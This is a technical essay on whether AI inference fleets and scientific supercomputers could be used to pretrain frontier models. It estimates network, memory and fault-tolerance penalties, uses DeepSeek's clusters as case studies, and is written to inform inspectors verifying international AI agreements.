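# Whether inference fleets and scientific supercomputers can train frontier AI models

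## What frontier pretraining needs from a cluster, and how to measure a mismatch

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day, and making one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix calculations of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Fast networks join thousands of accelerators into a cluster. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The same type of accelerator can do all of this work, and many accelerators also run scientific simulations.

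That overlap complicates any agreement that limits the training of frontier models. The operator of a cluster will tell an inspector what the machines are for, such as serving a chatbot or modelling the climate. To decide how much assurance the declared purpose gives, the inspector has to work out whether the cluster could pretrain a frontier model anyway, and how much time and hardware its operator would waste in trying.

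*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors locate AI chips, exclude the facilities that could not support a large training run, and check what the remaining ones are doing. Excluding facilities by their declared purpose would be convenient if that purpose reliably showed that they could not support such a run. This would affect a lot of hardware, since the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

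Scher and Thiergart warn that exclusion gets harder if many small sites can train one model together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues go further and assume that spreading a run over several data centres costs almost no efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic and adopt it so that their proposals will still work if it proves true. The real loss depends on the machines and the training method, and much of it can be estimated with fairly simple arithmetic.

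### One training step, divided among thousands of chips

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Each training step starts with a batch of data split into tokens (roughly, fragments of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers and measure how badly the model predicted each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers and compute a gradient for every parameter, which describes how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust every parameter a little, and the next step starts from the new values.

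Training a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports the same total.

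No single accelerator could hold a frontier model or finish training it, so engineers split the work across many accelerators in several ways at once. Each way loads the cluster's two networks differently. The scale-up network joins a small group of accelerators with very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink within a server or rack. The scale-out network joins those groups into a cluster, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet, though many scientific supercomputers use Slingshot. It runs at roughly a tenth of the scale-up network's speed or less.

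Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own slice of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups sum their gradients in an all-reduce so that every copy makes the same update. This moves a lot of data, but only once per step, and much of the transfer can overlap with the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips, which share every matrix multiplication. The chips exchange partial results several times per layer, and the calculation stalls until those results arrive. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study of large clusters of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, concludes that NVLink may be the only network fast enough for these exchanges. At the time, tensor-parallel groups commonly had eight chips, the number in one H100 server.

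In pipeline parallelism, successive blocks of layers sit on different chips. Each block sends its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and gradients travel in the opposite direction. Patel and Nishball rate this communication as lighter than that of tensor parallelism but heavier than that of data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism also wastes chip time, because chips late in the pipeline are idle at the start of a step and chips early in it are idle in the middle.

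The remaining method, expert parallelism, applies to mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of these models contain a large number of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic because most parameters are not used for any given token. However, the experts are on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back in every such layer, and any chip may need to send data to any other. This all-to-all pattern is the hardest one to handle for a network with some low-bandwidth links.

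Engineers put the methods that communicate most on the fastest links. In the usual arrangement, as Patel and Nishball describe it, tensor parallelism runs inside the server, pipeline parallelism between servers in the same "island" of well-connected chips, and data parallelism between islands. So even a cluster built for training has some slower links. In a design that Meta used for clusters of up to 32,000 GPUs, the links between the eight islands offered a seventh of the bandwidth available inside them. Some developers economise further. According to Patel and Nishball, one major firm joined its training islands over ordinary front-end Ethernet, the network that brings in data and user traffic, and Google did the same between its largest groups of TPUs. An inspector therefore cannot rule out that two halls of accelerators can train together just because only a front-end network connects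 them.

### How the three kinds of cluster are usually built

The table gives typical features. Individual machines depart from them, sometimes a long way.

| | Training cluster | Inference fleet | Scientific supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up group | 8 accelerators in a server, or 72 in newer Nvidia racks | Often the same servers and racks | Commonly 4 to 8 accelerators in a node |
| Scale-out network | Dedicated back-end network, about 400 Gb/s per accelerator or more | Front-end network for requests; back-end network anywhere from absent to training-grade | One low-latency network for messages and files, often 100 to 200 Gb/s per accelerator |
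| Topology | Islands with full bandwidth inside, thinner links between | Many separate serving groups behind load balancers | Dragonfly (dense clumps of switches with fewer links between them) or fat tree |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory with room for training state | High-bandwidth memory for weights and for the caches of live conversations | High-bandwidth memory, often with large processor memory beside it |
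| Storage | Fast drives inside each server, plus a store for checkpoints | Enough to load model weights | Large file system that all nodes share |
| Number formats | 16-bit and 8-bit | 8-bit and 4-bit | 64-bit, with 16-bit on the same chips |
| Response to faults | Spare servers, checkpoints, restart of the whole job | Other groups take over the requests | Checkpoints, and resubmission to a queue |

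Most of the differences between a training cluster and an inference fleet come from the structure of their workloads. A user's request needs one running copy of the model. An operator with more users adds more copies, which exchange little data with each other. Juniper's *Inference Requirements*, a network vendor's guide, accordingly judges an inference network by how quickly and steadily it carries requests and answers between clients and servers, and contrasts this with the heavy GPU-to-GPU traffic of training. The guide describes what inference requires, but operators often buy more, so an inference fleet may have a network that its declared work hardly uses. They may order one standard server for everything because a single design is easier to purchase and repair and because they want to move chips between jobs. Serving a very large mixture-of-experts model can also require a fast network.

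Scientific supercomputers are more like training clusters than their purpose suggests. Like a training run, a climate or fluid simulation divides one calculation among thousands of chips that must exchange results at every time step, and it saves checkpoints in case a node fails. Simulations send many small messages, often between neighbouring parts of a grid, and need low latency, but training sums large arrays across all the chips at once and needs high bandwidth. Simulations also read and write far more data per unit of arithmetic, which is why scientific machines have big shared file systems. None of these differences prevents pretraining, whose storage needs are modest apart from checkpoints.

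Scientists rate supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, but pretraining needs only 16-bit or, increasingly, 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process several times faster. A supercomputer's headline rating therefore understates its capacity for pretraining. If the maker of an inference chip quotes its 4-bit speed, that rating may overstate the chip's capacity, because the chip may be much slower in the formats a training run would use.

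Clusters also differ in size. In 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts, while El Capitan, the largest supercomputer in the US national laboratories, draws about 30. Commercial sites have since grown much faster than public ones.

### Useful compute, the efficiency penalty and the size gap

One formula covers all three kinds of machine:

useful compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × goodput × time

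Peak rate is the arithmetic speed listed on the chip's data sheet for the number format the training run uses. Utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations while the job is running; waiting for the network lowers it. Goodput is the share of running time that yields lasting progress, after failures and restarts. Some published utilisation figures already account for lost time, so multiplying them by goodput counts the loss twice.

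The formula gives two comparisons. The efficiency penalty is the number of chip-hours a training run needs on a given cluster, divided by the number it would need on a purpose-built cluster of the same chips. Because the chips are the same, only utilisation and goodput can differ. If a training cluster achieves 40% utilisation and 90% goodput, and a converted fleet achieves 30% and 80%, the penalty is 0.36 divided by 0.24, or 1.5. A large penalty means that the cluster suits training badly. The size gap is how much longer the whole cluster would need for a reference frontier run than the 100 days taken as normal, and it may be large only because the cluster is small.

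A hundred days is a reasonable norm for the length of a frontier pretraining run. According to Patel and Nishball, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Epoch AI finds that runs have been lengthening by about 1.4 times a year, but that a run of more than about nine months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and algorithms could overtake it. A size gap above roughly 2.7 would stretch a hundred-day run past that limit, so no ordinary company would attempt the run on that cluster alone. This reasoning is weaker under an agreement, because a government that cannot get more chips might accept a two-year run if progress elsewhere has slowed.

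The reference run uses 10^27 FLOP, a round number about twice the compute of the largest run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run should have passed 10^27 FLOP during 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether a run of that size would happen by June 2027.

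Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests lower compute requirements for frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), summarises his statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about what the statement means for treaties, reports that the count includes reinforcement learning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, an outsider commenting in the thread, guesses about 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Claude Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a model aimed at 2027 hardware. McCandlish added that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, which should lower confidence in figures such as Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models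 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP is a demanding standard, and a cluster that falls short of it may still matter a great deal. Every size gap is ten times smaller for a run of 10^26 FLOP and a hundred times smaller for one of 10^25, the level at which Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation begin. The efficiency penalty stays about the same as long as the model and the number of chips do not change much.

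One H100 peaks at about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, which Patel and Nishball report for models with a trillion parameters or more, and 90% goodput, it delivers about 3.1 × 10^21 useful FLOP in 100 days. The reference run would therefore need about 325,000 H100s for 100 days, or 780 million chip-hours. In 8-bit arithmetic, the peak doubles but utilisation falls to about 35%, so the run would need about 186,000 chips. *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one job at the same 16-bit efficiency, the run would take about 22 days, a size gap of roughly 0.2.

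### Memory: serving a model and training it

Suppose the reference model has 2 trillion parameters. To serve it, an operator can store each parameter in one byte, so the weights take about 2 terabytes (TB). Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory each, would just hold them. The operator needs more H100s because every live conversation also occupies memory.

The usual estimate for training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight in the format used for arithmetic, two for its gradient, four for a more precise master copy of the weight, and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, this training state takes 32 TB, sixteen times the memory needed to serve the model. It would fill the memory of 400 H100s before any activations are stored.

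Engineers can reduce the 16 bytes per parameter. Patel and Nishball give up to 10.8 TB for the weights and optimizer values of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or up to six bytes per parameter. At six bytes, the reference model would need 12 TB. Engineers can also split the optimizer values among the copies of the model in a data-parallel run, so that no copy holds them all. The weights and gradients alone then take 8 TB per copy.

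The sixteenfold difference is therefore less of an obstacle for a cluster of ordinary GPUs than it sounds. A fleet that serves the model to many users holds dozens or hundreds of copies, and its total memory far exceeds 32 TB. But training requires hundreds of chips to cooperate on one copy, instead of dozens. The difference is a bigger problem for chips with very little memory of their own, and for fleets whose serving groups are poorly connected to each other.

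### What a slower network costs

This example assumes that one copy of the reference model occupies 288 GPUs, or four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and that each training step includes 10 seconds of arithmetic. Each GPU holds 1/288 of the training state, about 111 GB, which is too much for an H100 and requires newer chips.

At the end of the step, the copies must combine their gradients. At two bytes per gradient, each copy holds 4 TB of them, or 13.9 GB per GPU. In an efficient all-reduce, each GPU sends nearly twice that, about 28 GB, because it sends data once to build up the sums and again to distribute them. A link of 400 gigabits per second moves 50 GB per second.

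| Scale-out link per GPU | Time to send 28 GB | Whole step, without overlap | Efficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.6 s | 10.6 s | 1 |
| 100 Gb/s | 2.2 s | 12.2 s | about 1.2 |
| 1 Gb/s | 222 s | 232 s | about 22 |

Cutting the bandwidth from 400 Gb/s to 100 Gb/s adds about 16% to the cost of the run, while cutting it to 1 Gb/s makes the run 22 times as expensive. Overlapping communication with computation widens this gap. In the best case, all gradient traffic happens during the backward pass, which removes the penalty at 100 Gb/s. At 1 Gb/s, the traffic takes 222 seconds, and at most ten seconds of it can overlap with arithmetic. Gradient traffic starts to take up most of the step when bandwidth falls to about 22 Gb/s, so a bandwidth cap, which some verification proposals include, would have to be well below that.

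The length of the step matters as much as the link speed. With 2 seconds of arithmetic per step and no overlap, the penalty for dropping from 400 to 100 Gb/s would be about 1.65. Developers can lengthen the step by using larger batches, but past a certain batch size the extra data improves the model less and less.

The example leaves out activation and expert traffic, whose effect depends on how the work is placed across the cluster. A hypothetical mixture-of-experts version of the model, with plausible round numbers, might have 60 expert layers, eight experts per token, activations of 10,000 two-byte values, and a million tokens per copy in each step. Tokens travel to their experts and back in both the forward and backward passes, which comes to about 133 GB per GPU per step, nearly five times the gradient traffic. NVLink in a current rack moves about 900 GB per second in each direction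 and would carry this traffic in 0.15 seconds. A scale-out link would take 2.7 seconds at 400 Gb/s and 10.7 seconds at 100 Gb/s, which could double the length of the step. A cluster with large scale-up groups can keep this traffic off the slower scale-out network, but one with four or eight accelerators per group often cannot, and the table then understates the penalty.

Pipeline traffic between the four racks is small by comparison, about 0.6 GB per GPU on the same assumptions. But it is split into many transfers, and a late transfer leaves the next rack idle.

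The location of the slow links also matters. The table assumes that every copy of the model sits behind one. If 85 copies instead share a well-connected island of 24,576 GPUs, a size that Patel and Nishball use for one of their designs, they can add up their gradients inside the island and send only the totals to other islands. That leaves about 0.33 GB per GPU for the outside link, which takes under 3 seconds even at 1 Gb/s per GPU. This is a minor delay, but the same bandwidth per GPU would slow training severely if the slow links surrounded each 288-chip copy. An inspector therefore learns little from measuring only the bandwidth leaving a building.

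Two fleets can face the same delay for different reasons, one because it has too few chips and the other because its network is slow. If the table's penalties roughly carry over to H100s, a fleet of 20,000 chips on 100 Gb/s links and a fleet of 400,000 chips on 1 Gb/s links both have a size gap of 18 or 19, or around five years for the reference run. The small fleet trains efficiently and would become a threat if its owner combined it with others like it. The large fleet already has enough chips, and its owner could reduce the gap by installing better switches and cables.

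### Interruptions

In ordinary pretraining, all copies of the model wait for one another at the end of each step, so one dead chip or loose cable can stop the entire job. Inference fleets rarely have this problem, because a failed group loses only its own requests and the rest keep running. Training goodput therefore depends on spare servers that are already switched on, frequent checkpoints, and tools that find the faulty part quickly, all of which an inference operator has little reason to have.

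Llama 3 405B, from 2024, remains the best documented large run and is a useful baseline, although it used less than a twentieth of the reference run's compute. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and as low as 38% on 16,384. Meta logged 466 interruptions over a 54-day period, a figure also reported in the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, attributes 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware, including 30.1% to GPU failures and 17.2% to failures of the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Automated recovery still kept effective training time above 90%.

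The formula gives about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 16,384 chips running for 54 days at 38% utilisation and 90% goodput. That is roughly two thirds of the run's total, as expected, since the log covers only part of the run.

Earlier runs did far worse. According to the same survey, Meta's OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 992 A100s, should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57, so 56% of the time was lost to failures. A purpose-built cluster with immature software can therefore take more than twice as long as an ideal one. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports better results from later systems: ByteDance's ByteRobust reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and its MegaScale reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs. The MegaScale result is for a model with 175 billion parameters, which is easier to run efficiently than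 one with 2 trillion.

Some faults lower utilisation by slowing a job without stopping it. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovery software, cites measurements in which network problems slowed 40 to 50% of large training jobs, by 15 to 35% on average. A converted inference fleet that shares its network with user traffic would presumably have more of these slowdowns.

The reference run would need many more chips than any of these logs cover, and failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. At Meta's failure rate per chip, 325,000 H100s would have an unexpected interruption about every nine minutes. If the chips were two and a half times as fast, the run would need fewer of them and the interval would be about 23 minutes. Meta lost at most about 19 minutes per interruption. Losing 19 minutes each time would prevent the H100 run from making any progress and would leave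 the run on faster chips very little time to train. Patel and Nishball reach a similar conclusion by considering only the cables. If each link lasts five years on average, the first of 100,000 links would fail in about 26 minutes, and a cluster that returned to a saved checkpoint after every failure would spend more time restarting than training.

Leading labs say they had largely solved recovery from server failures by 2024. A spare server copies the missing state from the memory of a healthy one over the back-end network. This takes a couple of seconds and loses at most one training step, whereas returning to the last checkpoint might lose 99. The method needs mostly software and a small reserve of chips, but it also depends on a fast network between copies of the model. Transferring a GPU's 80 GB of memory takes 1.6 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link and almost eleven minutes over a 1 Gb/s link.

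## DeepSeek's GPU fleet, which serves users by day and trains at night

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, uses the same GPU fleet to serve users and to train models. *Day 6*, DeepSeek's description of the fleet from early 2025, covers the service behind its V3 and R1 models. Both models have the same mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters and run on servers (nodes) that each hold eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. The service uses every node during the day, when demand peaks. At night, DeepSeek reassigns some nodes to research and training. If an operator declared these machines as an inference fleet, the declaration would be accurate for most of the day.

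### Why serving the model takes a fast network

Most layers of V3 contain 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, the model picks eight of the 256, so it uses only 37 billion of its parameters, and serving one user takes little computation. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that with many users, different tokens activate different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all 671 billion parameters. A GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory, which takes just as long for one token as for several hundred. The operator therefore wants every expert to receive many tokens, which requires a large batch because each routed expert receives on average only one thirty-second of them.

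A server with eight H800s has 640 GB of GPU memory, too little for V3's weights, which take 671 GB at one byte per parameter. Conversations need memory too, because the model keeps a cache of intermediate values for every earlier token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts this cache at about 70 KB per token. Conversations in DeepSeek's service averaged about 5,000 tokens, so each conversation's cache took about 0.35 GB. Each server generated about 14,800 tokens per second and each user received 20 to 22, so a server must have been handling roughly 700 conversations at once. If a batch held only one server's conversations, each expert would process about 22 tokens per step. Pooling the conversations of 18 servers raises that to about 400.

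DeepSeek divides its inference service into prefill, which processes the user's prompt, and decode, which writes the answer one token at a time. A prefill unit spans four nodes, and each of its GPUs holds nine routed experts and the shared expert. A decode unit spans 18 nodes, with two routed experts and the shared expert on each GPU. A few months earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described decode units of 40 nodes.

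This layout sends tokens between servers at almost every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast the service could generate answers if communication were the only limit. They assume that each GPU handles 32 tokens and sends each token to nine experts. Each expert receives about 7,000 values per token at one byte each and returns the same number at two bytes each. Over a 400 Gb/s link, this takes 121 microseconds per layer. The service alternates between two half-batches so that one can compute while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer. Over 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. By the same formula, 100 Gb/s links would lower the limit to 17 tokens per second, and 1 Gb/s links would take six seconds per token.

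So anyone who serves a model like V3 from eight-GPU servers in this way will have bought a network fit for training. DeepSeek's serving and training software also overlap. During prefill, tokens move between servers by the same method as in training, and the company's communication library, DeepEP, handles both. Most matrix multiplications use 8-bit numbers in both serving and training.

### What the freed hours could train

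In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, DeepSeek's service occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. If 278 is the size of the fleet, an average of 51.25 nodes, or 18%, were free. At eight GPUs per node, that comes to 9,840 GPU-hours a day, or 3.6 million a year. The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so a year of free hours would be enough to train it again. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the free hours are worth about $7 million a year, which is reason enough for an operator to use them.

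The freed hours provide little compute by the standard of frontier training. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the parameters used for each token. At the same efficiency, a year of freed hours would supply about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP reference run. Even if all 278 nodes trained full time, the size gap would be about 150. The fleet's size prevents frontier pretraining, not its network. With the same daily cycle, a fleet of about 500,000 H800s would free enough hours in a year for the reference run, and one of 50,000 would free enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

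The 18% figure covers one day, a few weeks after the release of R1 had drawn a rush of new users. An operator with customers in every time zone would probably see demand vary less over the day. DeepSeek also doesn't break down "research and training", which could mean small experiments or reinforcement learning as easily as pretraining.

Training only at night would lose little efficiency. If all the free hours fell within an eight-hour night, DeepSeek would have 154 spare nodes, or about 1,230 GPUs. That is enough for V3's training layout, which needs 1,024 GPUs for one copy of the model. Every morning the job would have to save about eight bytes per parameter, or 5.4 TB. DeepSeek's older cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, saves checkpoints at more than 10 GB per second per node, and at that speed 154 nodes would finish in a few seconds if the storage servers kept up. Even if stopping and restarting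 wasted ten minutes a night, the loss would be about 2%. But V3's pretraining, which took less than two months on a full cluster, would take about 270 nights, which is close to the nine-month limit beyond which Epoch AI considers a run not worth starting.

### Training V3 on GPUs with reduced NVLink

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with US export rules. It has less 64-bit performance, which AI training does not need, and its NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB per second instead of 900, counting both directions. These cuts did not affect the scale-out network, and DeepSeek gave every GPU its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port. In practice, a GPU could send about 160 GB per second to other GPUs in its server and 40 to 50 GB per second to other servers. The scale-up network was therefore three to four times as fast as the scale-out network, instead of the usual factor of about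 nine.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 of these chips, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million covers all three stages at $2 per GPU-hour but excludes earlier research and test runs.

The engineers planned the run around the weak NVLink. They avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink, by saving enough memory elsewhere. They divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. They also changed the model by adding a routing rule that limits each token's eight experts to at most four servers. Without the rule, those experts could be in eight different servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs.

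Even so, moving the tokens took about as long as the arithmetic, and doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the length of the run. DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs part of one micro-batch's forward pass with part of another's backward pass, so that the data of one can travel while the chip computes the other. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nearly all of the communication then happens during computation. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU have to manage the traffic instead of calculating.

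DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, but the timings that Zhao and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much the reduced NVLink slowed training. A training step lasted 19.9 seconds, including about 2.1 seconds of idle time in the pipeline. If a better scale-up network had removed that idle time and returned all 20 processing units to arithmetic, training would have been about 1.3 times as fast. An H100 cluster would still have had some idle time and some processing units diverted from arithmetic, so the real slowdown from these two causes was probably smaller.

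V3's utilisation was around 20% of the H800's 8-bit peak, well below the 35% assumed earlier for an 8-bit reference run. Zhao and colleagues give 38.9%, or 43.7% under a looser way of counting attention, but both figures are shares of the chip's 16-bit peak. V3 did most of its multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 38 to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3 on H100s. Only part of the shortfall from 35% can come from the network. V3's many small experts are hard to run efficiently, and the H800 adds up 8-bit products so coarsely that DeepSeek had to move partial sums to other circuits to keep them accurate.

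The run's goodput is less certain. DeepSeek says training was very stable and it never had to return to an earlier state of the model. But the total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly the 180,000 it quotes per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so it seems to have been calculated from normal training speed and may omit time lost to faults.

V3 is good evidence that a strong scale-out network can make up for a weak scale-up network, but not that training tolerates weak links everywhere. With 100 Gb/s per GPU, V3's token traffic would have taken four times as long as its arithmetic. Only a quarter of that traffic would have overlapped with the arithmetic, so the run would have taken about four times as long. V3 is also a small run by current standards, about a three-hundredth the size of the reference run. Its network design supports up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues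 say policy and regulatory constraints kept the actual number to just over 2,000.

### Fire-Flyer 2, with one network port for eight GPUs

DeepSeek's previous cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, did have a weak scale-out network. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company built it in 2021 from 10,000 PCIe A100s, which plug into a server's standard expansion slots. The cluster was built for deep learning in general, at a time when most models were small. Its GPUs had no NVLink at first, but DeepSeek added bridges that joined them in pairs once large language models became important. Each group of eight GPUs shared a single 200 Gb/s port, or 25 Gb/s per GPU, and that port also carried the storage traffic. The paper compares the design with a cluster of the same size made of Nvidia's DGX-A100 servers.

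| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Between pairs of GPUs | Among all eight GPUs |
| Network ports per server | One, 200 Gb/s | Nine, 200 Gb/s each |
| 16-bit matrix speed per GPU, measured | 220 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 263 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
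| Relative total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

An and colleagues summarise this as 80% of the performance for half the cost. The performance figure depends heavily on the matrix test, which runs inside one GPU and so reveals almost nothing about the network. Their scaling tests are more useful here. When they trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, going from 64 GPUs to 512 cut the time per step from 64.1 seconds to 9.7. They call this 91% parallel efficiency, though the step times work out at 82%. The absolute speed was respectable: if their batch size counts sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 512 GPUs reached about 42% utilisation. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters kept 93% of its efficiency when they went from 40 GPUs to 320, and 76% at 640.

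Much of this performance came from software that DeepSeek wrote itself. On these servers, Nvidia's standard communication library moved only 1.6 to 4.8 GB per second between nodes. DeepSeek's replacement, HFReduce, copies the gradients from a server's eight GPUs into main memory, adds them up on the CPU, and sends only the sum over the network. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB per second, and more than 10 after the NVLink bridges were added. It cut training time in half on one image-recognition model. A cluster's efficiency penalty therefore depends partly on who is using it, and an inspector who measured the penalty with off-the-shelf software could overestimate it by a factor of two.

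Even with clever software, Fire-Flyer 2 was not suitable for a model like V3. The token traffic would take 16 times as long at 25 Gb/s as at 400 Gb/s. The A100's arithmetic is also about a third as fast, which narrows the gap, but communication would still take about five times as long as computation. An and colleagues evidently anticipated the problem, since their plan for the next cluster, meant for mixture-of-experts models, gives each GPU its own network port.

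DeepSeek also had the tools to switch servers between jobs before it had many users. Fire-Flyer 2's scheduler can interrupt any job, let it save its state, reassign its servers and resume it later. Training jobs already save a checkpoint about every five minutes, and a weekly test removes faulty servers before they can stop a run.

### How other operators build serving fleets

DeepSeek could be a special case. It trains the models it serves and writes its own communication software, and export controls have given it an unusually strong reason to share chips between jobs. An ordinary cloud company might build a simpler fleet.

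Its serving method, at least, spread quickly. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* described an open-source version running on 12 rented servers, each with eight H100s. It had separate prefill and decode pools, spread the experts over many servers, and nearly matched the throughput that DeepSeek had reported. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. Huawei's engineers used the same split between prefill and decode as their point of comparison in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a system that joins 384 of the company's own accelerators. *The role of compute cluster networking for AI training and inference*, by the cloud company Nebius, likewise says that both inference and training move data over the links within and between servers.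 All of this is consistent with a fleet that could switch between serving and training as easily as DeepSeek's.

Rack-scale systems have since made serving less dependent on fast scale-out networks. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the NVL72, would raise the communication limit for V3 from 67 tokens per second to about 1,200, a theoretical figure they had not tested. By June 2026, Shan, Quilici and Chen were benchmarking DeepSeek's newer 1.6-trillion-parameter model, V4, on the GB300 version of the rack (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, V4 fills less than a tenth of that rack's memory, so all of its experts can fit in one rack and the traffic between them need not leave it.

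The operator of such racks could do without a back-end network. The prompts and answers passing through one of DeepSeek's servers amount to only a few megabits per second. Separate prefill and decode pools need more bandwidth, because the prefill pool has to send the decode pool the cache for each prompt. At the speed LMSYS measured and 70 KB per token, a prefill server sends out about 29 Gb/s, or roughly 4 Gb/s per GPU, which is about a hundredth of the bandwidth in a training cluster.

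No large operator is known to have published the design of a fleet without a back-end network, so the penalty has to be calculated. The table below uses the mixture-of-experts version of the earlier 2-trillion-parameter model, with 10 seconds of arithmetic per step and no overlap between arithmetic and communication. The calculation assumes that expert traffic stays inside the rack in a 72-GPU system but has to leave the server in an eight-GPU one.

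| Link per GPU between serving groups | Penalty with 72-GPU racks | Penalty with 8-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, a training-grade back-end network | 1 | 1 |
| 25 Gb/s, as in Fire-Flyer 2 | about 1.8 | about 5 |
| 4 Gb/s, enough to hand over V3's caches | about 6 | about 25 |
| 1 Gb/s | about 22 | about 100 |

These numbers are rough, especially those in the right-hand column. A developer with only eight-GPU servers could reduce the penalty by restricting routing, as DeepSeek did, or by training a dense model. At 25 Gb/s, overlap could also reduce the penalty for racks to about 1.2.

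Fleets would train much less efficiently if their serving groups were connected by only a few gigabits per second per GPU. In early 2025, an operator who wanted to serve a model like V3 efficiently could hardly have built such a fleet, because the model's experts had to be spread over many servers, which required fast links between them. With 72-GPU racks, building one has become a sensible way to save money. An operator could accurately declare either this kind of fleet or DeepSeek's as "inference", and an inspector could tell them apart only by looking at the switches and cables.

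Adding the missing network later would cost far less than the GPUs did. In An and colleagues' price comparison, the full network made up 17% of the DGX-A100 cluster's total price.

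## Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip that can also train

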